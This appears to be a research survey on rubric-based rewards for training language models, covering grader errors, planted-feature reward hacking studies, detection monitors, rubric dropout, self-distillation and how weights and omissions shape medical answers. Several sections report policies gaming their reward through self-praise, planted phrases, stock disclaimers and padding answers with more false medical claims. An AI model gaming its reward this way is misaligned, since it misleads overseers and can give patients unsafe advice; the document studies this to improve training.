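Calling three expensive models at every checkpoint is beyond many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed how probable the policy found the tokens of those answers, once with the rubric in view and once without:

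gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a lower probability without the rubric than with it. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four runs the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader the gap stopped closing in mid-training, but a developer watching the grader's reward would have had no reason to stop until the end. Stopping each medical run at the best value of the gap would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent when following the training grader.

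This is useful for deciding when to stop, but it doesn't identify which criteria went wrong. It also compares the policy with the policy's own reading of the rubric. If the policy counted a mild suggestion as "urges" when given the rubric, the gap could close while the answers drifted from what the physician meant.

### Planting the error on purpose

In ordinary training nobody knows the true score, so nobody can say when cheating began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a known error in the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric and a second checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives

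reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The head-injury rubric gives a bonus of 0.5 for its most important criterion. The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise. Self-praise also occurs without planting. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a study in which policies misled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own work.

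The team trained on two sets of prompts, one of general instructions and the other from HealthBench, with one feature per run. Cheating took hold in six of the eight runs. In the table, the odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers over the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. The test score is from either IFBench, which tests instruction following, or HealthBench.

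| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Cheating began at step | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

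Without a planted feature, training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 on instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All six runs in which the model cheated ended below these trained scores, and four ended below the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered scores the most.

Within each set of prompts, the more often a feature had accompanied good answers early on, the sooner the policy found it. The researchers think this is because training reinforces the feature along with the good answer that contains it. There were only six runs, but the pattern fits what Lyu and colleagues found. It is a problem for rubrics, because an answer that almost meets a criterion usually gets much else right. How fast a feature then spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When told to use the fixed format, Qwen3-4B did so in 66 per cent of trials, compared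 with 95 per cent or more for the other features, and the format spread far more slowly.

CHERRL could test ways of detecting cheating because the step at which it began was known. One method used a language-model agent to compare early and late answers in the training logs, without seeing the separate scores. The best version's estimate of when cheating began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read one step at a time each missed three of the six cases. An expert who audits only the final answers can't compare them with earlier ones either, and a stock phrase can look harmless unless the auditor knows how rarely the policy used to write it.

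### Hiding part of the rubric

A model gains the most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a new random selection of criteria from each rubric at every step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt were graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

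The team, also at Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from other collections, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded the answers. In medicine with the full rubric, the policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy. A criterion is overclaimed if GPT-4o-mini credits it and Claude rejects it.

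| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine: Claude's score | Overclaimed | Science: Claude's score | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| about 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| about 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The policies reached similar best scores with and without dropout, so dropout mostly slows the later decline. In science, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave a worse result than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer.

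Rubrics often repeat a demand in different words, so a shortcut that exploits one criterion can still earn reward from its duplicate when the first is removed. If the software independently removes each of the two criteria half the time, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps. Removing similar criteria together raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues ran nearly all settings only once, and they present their explanation of why dropout works as an intuition.

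Dropout doesn't change how the grader judges each criterion. In the head-injury example, the lenient grader credits answer B with every merit and no faults, and finds that answer A lacks only the note about the drug. B therefore scores at least as high as A whichever criteria the software removes. Dropout helps when a shortcut gains its points through a few criteria, but it can't help when the grader misreads so much of the rubric that it prefers the worse answer no matter which criteria remain.

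### Self-grading

A frozen copy of the policy can also serve as its grader. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used this method to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. One language model read scientific papers and extracted a research goal and a list of criteria from each, and another selected the ten best criteria. The policy wrote a plan for the goal without seeing the criteria. The frozen copy could see them when it graded the plan, which made checking a plan easier than writing one.

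The grader also had seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and overlooking no flaws. For each criterion, it had to list the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke, and it counted the criterion as met only if the list was empty. In early experiments the plans had grown much longer, since a long plan touches on more criteria and model graders tend to give longer plans higher scores. The team therefore penalised any plan over a fixed length, but did not limit how long the policy could reason beforehand.

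Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70 per cent of the goals, and approved 84 per cent of the criteria. Across several fields, a jury of stronger models found relative improvements of 12 to 22 per cent.

This result is surprisingly good, because Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most lenient grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' table. The two studies used different tasks, though, and possibly different versions of the model. Having to list faults may also have made the grader stricter, and the length limit removed one of the easiest shortcuts. Goel and colleagues argue that an imperfect grader is good enough if its scores tend to rise when answers improve, and here people who had no part in the training confirmed that they did. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, cite the same paper for the concern that gains under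 self-grading may not carry over to stronger judges. The experts checked only machine learning plans, where they could tell a sound plan from one that merely covers the rubric.

### Training without a grader

If training leads a model to exploit the grader's mistakes, a developer might try to train without a grader. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, build on the fact that a model scores far higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B met 33 per cent of the medical criteria, by weight, without the rubric and 78 per cent with it. Their method aims to teach the model to answer as though it had the rubric when it doesn't.

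The method uses two copies of the same model. The student receives only the prompt and writes an answer. The frozen teacher receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Where the student writes that it would be good to have the father looked at, a teacher given the physician's first criterion might assign more probability to "take him to an emergency department now". The student gets a correction at every token, whereas GRPO would give it one number for the whole answer.

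The team compared this with GRPO on four models, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's grader and GPT-5.4 to score the results. The average gains were almost equal:

- in medicine, 6.1 points for distillation and 5.9 for GRPO
- in science, 4.9 points for distillation and 4.5 for GRPO

Distillation avoided about a million grading calls in medicine, each covering a whole rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as its grader, GRPO matched distillation in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2 to 35.9. Distillation had transferred only about a fifth of the improvement the rubric provides in medicine and a ninth in science, and it can't make the student better than the teacher is when given the rubric.

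The more striking difference was that the answers made more medical claims after training, and a larger share of them were judged false. In a check on 300 HealthBench prompts, a language model counted 15.8 medical claims per answer before training and judged 30.5 per cent of them false, or about 5 per answer. After GRPO it counted 38.4 and judged 45.1 per cent false, or about 17 per answer. After distillation it counted 25.8 and judged 35.1 per cent false, or about 9 per answer. Rezaei and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence because a model did the counting, but it is what one would expect if a policy learns to mention everything a lenient grader might credit.

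Distillation removes the reward for finding the grader's mistakes, and with it much of the pressure that drove up the exploitation rate. But the frozen copy now has to interpret the criteria. If it counts a mild suggestion as "urges", the student learns to make mild suggestions, although it has no incentive to look for still milder ones that might pass. A grader gives a verdict on each criterion, often with a reason, that the physician could read and dispute. The frozen copy produces only token probabilities, so she would have to read the trained model's answers to find out how the copy interpreted her first criterion.

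## How verdicts are combined when criteria pull apart

Even if the grader's verdict matched the physician's on every criterion, the reward could still rank the answers in an order she would reject, because the ranking also depends on how much the formula counts one serious fault against several merits.

### The price of a fault

Weights determine how much one criterion counts against another. The physician subtracts 8 points for saying that waiting is safe, and adds 5 for three warning signs and 3 for the note about the drug. Whether or not she thought of it this way, the penalty for the dangerous statement exactly cancels the points for the other two.

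Suppose the policy writes two more answers. Answer C urges the family to go to an emergency department today and meets all the other positive criteria, but adds that they can safely wait for tomorrow's appointment if he feels fine. Answer D only tells them plainly to go to an emergency department today. The table gives the rewards for these answers and for answer A, which lacks only the note about the drug, under four rules that all divide by the 20 positive points.

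| Rule | Answer A | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault costs 8 points | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The fault costs 2 points | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The fault cancels all credit | 0.85 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Urging and avoiding the fault form one 10-point item | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With the physician's weights, C ties with D, even though a family that read C could reasonably stay at home. If the penalty is below 3 points, C beats both A and D. PRBench's mildest level for faults allows a penalty of 1 to 3 points, so an expert who wrongly chooses that level can give C, the dangerous answer, the highest score of the three.

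Long rubrics make this more likely. The 8-point penalty lowers an answer's score by 0.40 when the positive criteria add up to 20 points. If a rubric has 30 positive criteria worth 5 points each, even PRBench's maximum penalty of 10 points lowers the score by only 0.07.

This problem occurs in a rubric from the training data of Gunjal and colleagues. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. None of the seven criteria penalises recommending the full dose. With the weights used in training, a short answer that gives the safe dose and explains the risk earns 0.49. An answer that works through the formula with the patient's data, calls the acidosis severe and recommends all 780 units earns 0.32 from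 a strict grader. Two other criteria ask for a calculation or an interpretation together with a note of caution. A grader that credited them without the caution would give the overdose 0.51, more than the safe answer earns.

A veto prevents an answer's merits from offsetting a particular fault. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics in which some criteria describe typical mistakes. If the grader confirms such a mistake, the answer loses all credit for its merits, even for a correct final answer. Their model beat one trained only on whether the final answer was right, but that comparison tests the whole rubric method, not the veto alone.

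A veto lets the physician state a priority without choosing a number, but it also makes the reward depend on a single verdict. If the grader wrongly finds the fault in answer A, the reward falls from 0.85 to 0 under a veto, compared with 0.45 under the 8-point penalty. If every answer in a group contains the fault, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some answers are much worse than others. A veto also doesn't help with the lenient grader, which gave answer B full marks because it didn't count "reasonable" as "safe".

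*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder rule, shown in the last row of the table. It groups several criteria into one item, and an answer earns the item's points only by satisfying all of them. Answer C then loses the 10 points for urging, which puts it behind D, but keeps the rest.

Criteria can also depend on one another. The note about the drug and the last dose is mainly for the emergency doctor, so it is worth little in an answer that advises keeping the man at home, but a sum still gives it the full 3 points. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a flat sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist. Its method links each rubric's criteria in a graph, uses the links to estimate the probability that each criterion holds, and weights the points by those probabilities.

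### One overall score instead of a sum

All these rules are forms of explicit aggregation, in which the grader judges each criterion separately and a fixed formula does the rest. Gunjal and colleagues used the absolute-weights formula. In implicit aggregation, the grader receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, with a label such as "essential" or "optional" on each criterion, and returns one whole number:

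implicit reward = the grader's rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

The grader's instructions are to "consider all rubrics holistically" and to give lower ratings to answers that violate several criteria, but they don't specify how much more an essential criterion should count than an optional one. The grader might give answer C a 2 because its last sentence undoes the first, or an 8 because of its four merits. The physician can't predict the rating, and she can't tell from the number alone which criterion made the difference.

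Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared the two methods by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on their 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers. In one baseline, the direct score, it marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another, it rated each answer against the reference answer.

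Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. It beat the direct score by a relative margin of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, and had a small but consistent lead over ratings against a reference answer. Explicit aggregation also improved on the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues call its fixed weights potentially brittle and hard to tune. They also say it is easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer. Implicit aggregation needs fewer grading requests because it makes one per answer, however many criteria the rubric has. One pass over 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each therefore takes 320,000 requests.

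This matters for the claim that rubric rewards keep experts in charge. In the same paper, the policy trained on physicians' rubrics also used implicit aggregation. The physicians chose the criteria, but GPT-4o-mini decided which to favor when two conflicted. If implicit aggregation is better, experts only supply a list of considerations, and we can no longer assume that a formula combines the verdicts as they would.

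There are three reasons not to draw that conclusion yet. First, the explicit method converted four labels into fixed numbers instead of using weights that an expert had set for each criterion. The experiment shows that a grader's overall rating can beat these fixed numbers, which are much easier to beat than the weights in PRBench, where lawyers chose a number for every criterion. Second, the sum included every mistaken verdict by GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' later test. Third, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the final models on HealthBench, so some of the gain there may come from the models learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. This problem doesn't affect the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is a multiple-choice test.

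The paper's second experiment on how graders rate answers used about 3,000 pairs, each made up of a clinician-approved answer and a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Graders of every size rated the better answer higher more often when they could see the rubric, and the smallest graders improved most. Because the worse answer was a degraded copy of the better one, these pairs test whether a grader notices damage, but they rarely require it to choose between an answer with more merits and one with fewer faults.

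### The case against overall impressions

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people, and the best-known result favours the sum. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at judging which factors matter and whether each counts for or against, but poor at combining them. He recommended having experts choose the factors and then simply adding them up.

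Dawes's evidence came from predictions that he could check against later facts. Clinical psychologists read the personality-test scores of 861 patients and judged whether each was neurotic or psychotic. Their judgments correlated 0.28 on average with the diagnosis, where 1 would be perfect, while a sum that weighted every test score equally reached 0.34. When judges predicted the grades of graduate students in Illinois, they reached 0.33 and the equal-weights sum reached 0.60. For an admissions committee at the University of Oregon, whose ratings Dawes compared with teachers' later opinions of the students, the figures were 0.19 and 0.48. Even random weights did better than the judges in all three cases, provided that each factor counted in the right direction.

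People weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, which a formula avoids. Factors that point to the same thing also tend to overlap, so sums with quite different weights rank people in much the same order. This is a serious challenge to implicit aggregation and equally to Sadler's teachers. Implicit aggregation leaves the combining of factors, which Dawes thought people do badly, to a grader's overall impression.

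Some of the results in Gunjal and colleagues' paper fit Dawes's view. The fixed, generic list of criteria did poorly, which shows that the choice of factors mattered a great deal. Importance labels mattered little. In a test with model-written rubrics, the policy scored 37.2 per cent on HealthBench with the labels and 38.8 without them. With only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9, so including the lesser criteria mattered more than labelling their importance. However, the overall rating beat the sum, the reverse of what Dawes found. The noisy verdicts may explain that, because his factors were recorded test scores and grades, which nobody had to judge from a text.

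Dawes could also check judgments against later outcomes, which graders of prose can't do. Nobody records whether the family went to hospital after reading the answer, or what the scan showed. If the standard is the physician's overall judgment, a sum of the criterion scores can come close to that judgment but can't beat it. His result applies to rubrics only if the aim is for patients to do well, and a developer would then need data on how they did.

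Adding up scores assumes that a point in someone's favour always counts in their favour, whatever the other factors are. This holds for grades, because better grades never make an applicant worse. It can fail for a medical answer. A list of warning signs is normally a merit, but if the answer also wrongly says that waiting is safe, the list may make staying at home look like a careful plan. The case for adding scores gets weaker the more the value of one sentence depends on another.

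A policy also changes to suit the formula that scores it, which the applicants in Oregon did not. If a penalty is too small, training favors answers that earn enough points for their merits to outweigh it, and these answers become common even if they were rare at first. An error in the weights that would hardly affect the ranking of a fixed set of applicants can thus determine what the policy learns. Dawes's argument is therefore strongest for a rubric made up of many comparable merits, and weakest where one fault should override the rest.

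### Weights that training sets

A third option is to let software work out the weights. Even when an expert fixes the weights, they don't always have the effect she intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that when a grader returns a degree of satisfaction rather than yes or no, equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally to the reward, even if the grader always scores the better answer higher. Suppose that on a 5-point criterion, the grader gives 0.95 to an answer that names three warning signs and 0.05 to one that doesn't, but on the vaguer 10-point criterion about urging, it gives only 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the 5-point criterion then adds 4.5 points, and meeting the 10-point criterion adds 2. A cut-off that turns the scores into yes or no restores the physician's weights but leaves many answers tied.

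*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, leaves the points out of the reward altogether. Test designers use item response theory to estimate a pupil's ability from the questions she got right, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. The paper's method, Rubric Response Theory, treats an answer as the pupil and each criterion as a question:

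probability that an answer of quality z meets a criterion = Φ(discrimination × (z − difficulty))

The probability that an answer meets a criterion is Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose, with invented values throughout, that "urges emergency assessment today" has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. A good answer, with a quality of 1, then meets it 98 per cent of the time, and a poor one, with a quality of −1, 2 per cent. If "uses plain words" has a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 79 and 66 per cent, so the verdict is weak evidence of quality. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording and the prompt, and training keeps updating the network as the policy's answers change. The reward is the quality that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, assuming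 that most answers are near the average.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the grader, this raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 percentage points over GRPO with fixed points, across four sets of prompts. On the harder criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. Each setting had one training run. The measure counts every criterion equally, so it can't show whether experts cared about the extra criteria met.

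The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric are signs of one shared quality. To test how well the model describes real verdicts, the researchers predicted each verdict on an answer from its other verdicts. For a given criterion, the model ranked an answer that met it above one that didn't 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. When the test also required telling easy criteria from hard ones, the model scored 79.5 per cent and the plain average 69.3. A version that gave every criterion the same discrimination, treating each as equally informative about the shared quality, scored 79.4. Estimating difficulty therefore helped, but estimating discrimination added almost nothing.

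A safety criterion may not be a sign of that shared quality. If the policy's best answers claim that waiting is safe as often as its worst ones do, avoiding the claim is no evidence of quality as the other criteria measure it, and the method gives the criterion almost no influence. Answer C would then receive nearly as much reward as it would without the dangerous sentence, whatever penalty the physician had chosen. The paper distinguishes how much a criterion should count, which the physician can judge and specifies in points, from how informative its verdict is, which the physician cannot judge and the model measures.

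The same estimates can also be used to save money by checking only some of the criteria. A policy trained with half the criteria came within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them. The selection favours criteria on which the answers are likely to differ, so it is likely to skip those that nearly every answer meets. These often include rules against rare but dangerous sentences.

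*MetaRubric* keeps more of the expert's ordering. For HealthBench it starts from the physicians' own criteria and points. Each criterion belongs to one of four classes: nice to have, should have, must have, and contraindication, meaning something the answer must not contain. Training runs in stages. At the end of each, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group of criteria, and the software adjusts the weights:

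new adjustment = old adjustment + step size × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

The weight is the class's starting weight multiplied by e to the power of the adjustment. A group gains weight if the policy fails it more often than average and loses weight otherwise. Two limits protect the expert's priorities. A more severe class must always outweigh a less severe one of the same type, and no weight may rise or fall by a factor larger than the smallest ratio between neighbouring classes. If the four classes started at 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, that ratio would be 8/6, so an 8-point penalty could rise to about 10.7 or fall to 6. At 10.7 points, answer C would earn 0.47 and no longer tie with answer D.

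In the paper's example, a question about a medical abstract, the policy overstated the evidence more often than it failed to use the evidence. The penalty for overstating rose from 6 to 8 points, and the credit for using the evidence fell from 6 to 5. Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, by 3.17 points and the score on a dental X-ray test by 4.40 points. Adjusting the weights mattered more on the X-rays, and rewording the criteria mattered more on HealthBench-Hard. These results again come from one run per setting.

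The order of the classes in these weights comes from the people who wrote the rubric, at least where physicians wrote it, and the emphasis within that order depends on what the policy currently gets wrong. Similarly, a teacher may spend more time on what her students find hard without changing her mind about what matters. But the failure rates that set this emphasis come from a grader. If it interprets "safe" as literally as the lenient grader did, it will record few failures on that criterion while the policy keeps telling families that waiting is reasonable, and the software will lower the penalty.

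## What a rubric leaves out

A formula can only combine verdicts on criteria in the rubric. Suppose the policy writes an answer that meets all four of the physician's positive criteria and never says that waiting is safe, but recommends ibuprofen, the dangerous painkiller that her rubric doesn't mention. Any careful grader would return the same five correct verdicts, and the answer would earn 20 points out of 20.

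An omission is something that affects the quality of an answer but no criterion covers. A better grader would not have counted "it would be good to have him looked at" as urging, but even a perfect grader would give the ibuprofen answer full marks. An overdose of sodium bicarbonate in Gunjal and colleagues' training data also went unpenalised because of an omission.

The classic example is the broken leg in Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will make his weekly visit to the cinema. This week he has broken his leg, but the formula has no term for that and still predicts the visit. Meehl thought a clinician should overrule a formula for a fact as plain as a broken leg, but very rarely otherwise, because people are too quick to see exceptions.

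In training, nobody can overrule the formula. A grading model may well have learned that ibuprofen is dangerous here, but it can only judge the listed criteria. Omissions also matter more in training than in Meehl's example, because a policy adapts to its reward. A fault that loses no points can become common if it tends to accompany something that earns them.

### The same answers, judged without the rubric

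Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a strong grader is enough to prevent this. They used the same panel of three models to compare the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better of their two graders. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of the prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it.

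Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges chose the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The reverse happened on 8.

In the comparison without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then overall. The judges saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first answer. The table shows the average ratings, and its last column gives the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

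| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained policy's answers covered more but scored worse on everything else. The drop in factual correctness is the most worrying for medical advice. On the judges' scale, a 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims, so the average answer moved about halfway from the first to the second.

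A stronger grader reduced the damage. In a separate comparison of all four training runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of the comparisons.

These judges had written instructions instead of the prompt's own rubric. They were instructed to mark down padding and drift, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. Those instructions are a short general rubric, and they cover faults that the training rubrics mostly left out. The experiment therefore shows a disagreement between two written standards, and we don't know how often physicians would agree with the second, because no physicians compared the answers. Conciseness is partly a matter of taste, but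 medical accuracy is not, and each of the three judges gave the trained policy a lower average for factual correctness, by 0.55 to 1.11 points.

### Why merits are easier to list than faults

To explain the result, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the grader has to check. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence criterion rewards it for not containing something. The table gives each kind's share of the total weight, with HealthBench's criteria for comparison. The last two columns show the share of available points on the training collection's kind of rubric that the policy earned before and after training.

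| Kind of criterion | Weight, training collection | Weight, HealthBench | Earned before | Earned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 8.6% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
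| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 14.7% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 22.5% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Training raised scores on criteria that require an answer to include something, and slightly lowered scores on criteria that require it to leave something out. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, which the policy can add to almost any answer with a stock sentence. But judges without the rubric rated the answers no safer than those from before training.

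A rubric that doesn't penalize false statements can reward a policy for adding claims that may be false. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 30 per cent chance of being false. If the rubric has 20 positive points, the sentence adds 0.1 × 5/20 = 0.025 to the expected reward, so the policy gains on average by adding it, and by adding another like it. A penalty of 2 points for each false statement would reverse this, because the expected loss of 0.6 points is larger than the expected gain of 0.5.

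The trained policy's answers did change in this direction. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they contained more medical claims and more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether these changes occurred together by comparing answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Pooling all prompts would be misleading because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors. Answers that earned more presence points tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20). Absence points were unrelated to length. Presence points were also unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong, which suggests that the extra errors came mostly from the extra claims.

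Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. Nobody trained a second policy on the same rubrics with more weight on faults. Longer answers, more errors and higher presence scores could all result from some other effect of training.

Still, any rubric is likely to focus more on merits than on faults. The physician can work out what a good answer contains by thinking about the patient, and the list is short. To list the faults, she has to imagine what other writers might say. They might recommend ibuprofen, aspirin or a hot bath, misstate how long the danger lasts, tell the daughter to stop the blood thinner for a week, or put the advice to go to hospital after ten paragraphs on the anatomy of the skull. If she adds a criterion against ibuprofen, the rubric still won't penalise an answer that recommends aspirin.

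Instead of listing each possible medical error, an expert could write one criterion that covers them all, such as "contains no medically incorrect statement". But the grader would then have to decide what is incorrect using its own knowledge rather than the expert's, which a detailed rubric was supposed to avoid.

### Whether experts leave out less

Language models wrote the rubrics in this experiment, so the finding may not apply to expert-written ones. Physicians put 22.5 per cent of HealthBench's weight on absence criteria, more than twice the share in RubricHub. Experts may also notice different things from models. *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written rubrics with human ones, includes a question that can't be answered without more information. The human rubric required a request for clarification. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer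 that calculated correctly with a made-up figure of 3 per cent.

Three-quarters of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward including particular content, and a policy gains the most by adding such content. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found that its starting model lost points on HealthBench mostly by leaving out required content and seldom by triggering a penalty.

Mahmoud and colleagues also scored their trained policy on HealthBench. Its score under the physicians' criteria rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent of the prompts where both comparisons had a winner. This was a much smaller margin than in the earlier comparison.

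The paper links the smaller margin to HealthBench's better balance of merits and faults. That balance can't explain why the ratings without the rubric fell less, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and these judges never saw them. A likelier reason is that the answers to HealthBench prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. A direct test would train a policy on physicians' rubrics and have other physicians compare its answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubrics. *MetaRubric* comes close, reporting that training Qwen3-8B on HealthBench raised the reward but lowered the score from three stronger judges. But those judges used the same rubrics, so the result reflects the grader's mistakes and can't show what the rubrics leave out.

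Another clue to what rubrics leave out is that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly under its own rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues mention this in one sentence of an appendix, without figures, as their reason for treating the answers as examples rather than ideal answers. The finding has several possible explanations.

The writers may have forgotten points that the rubrics list, or the grader may refuse credit for something that a patient would understand without being told. The writers may also have kept their answers short, which tends to lower scores. *MDIA* (2026) reports results for a system of several cooperating models on 525 prompts from HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for questions from clinicians. The system's answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, against 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, because the short ones left out required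 points.

The explanation that matters most here is that a good doctor leaves out some of what is worth saying, while the rubrics list all of it. She may tell the daughter only to go to hospital now, because a frightened person who has to read a page may not leave the house. No ordinary criterion gives points for leaving sentences out. If that is why the human answers score low, the rubrics omit a real part of the doctors' skill. To choose between the explanations, other physicians would have to compare the human answers with high-scoring model answers, again without the rubric.

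### Charging for faults and for length

One remedy is to add criteria for faults, as PRBench does with negative points. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as future work, but their results show that a few such criteria aren't enough. Their training reward already gave points for avoiding named faults, though with only 5 per cent of the weight, and the policy earned fewer of these points after training than before.

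Finding the right faults to add is the harder part. One step in Tkachenko and colleagues' method for generating rubrics has a model write deliberately bad answers that the current rubric may fail to catch. In a second call, a model lists each answer's defects without seeing the rubric, and in a third, a model turns those defects into new criteria. This step added about four criteria per rubric and raised the average rank correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round. But that test uses the expert rubrics as the standard, so it can't show whether the method finds faults that the experts left out.

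A second remedy is to charge for length. OpenAI introduced an adjustment with HealthBench Professional, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies it to HealthBench Hard, with a higher rate:

adjusted score = score − rate × (length in characters − 2,000)

The score adjustment for length is 0.0000294 per character for Professional and 0.0000784 for Hard, measured from 2,000 characters. On Hard, an answer of 3,000 characters therefore loses 0.078, or 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and an answer of 1,000 characters gains the same amount.

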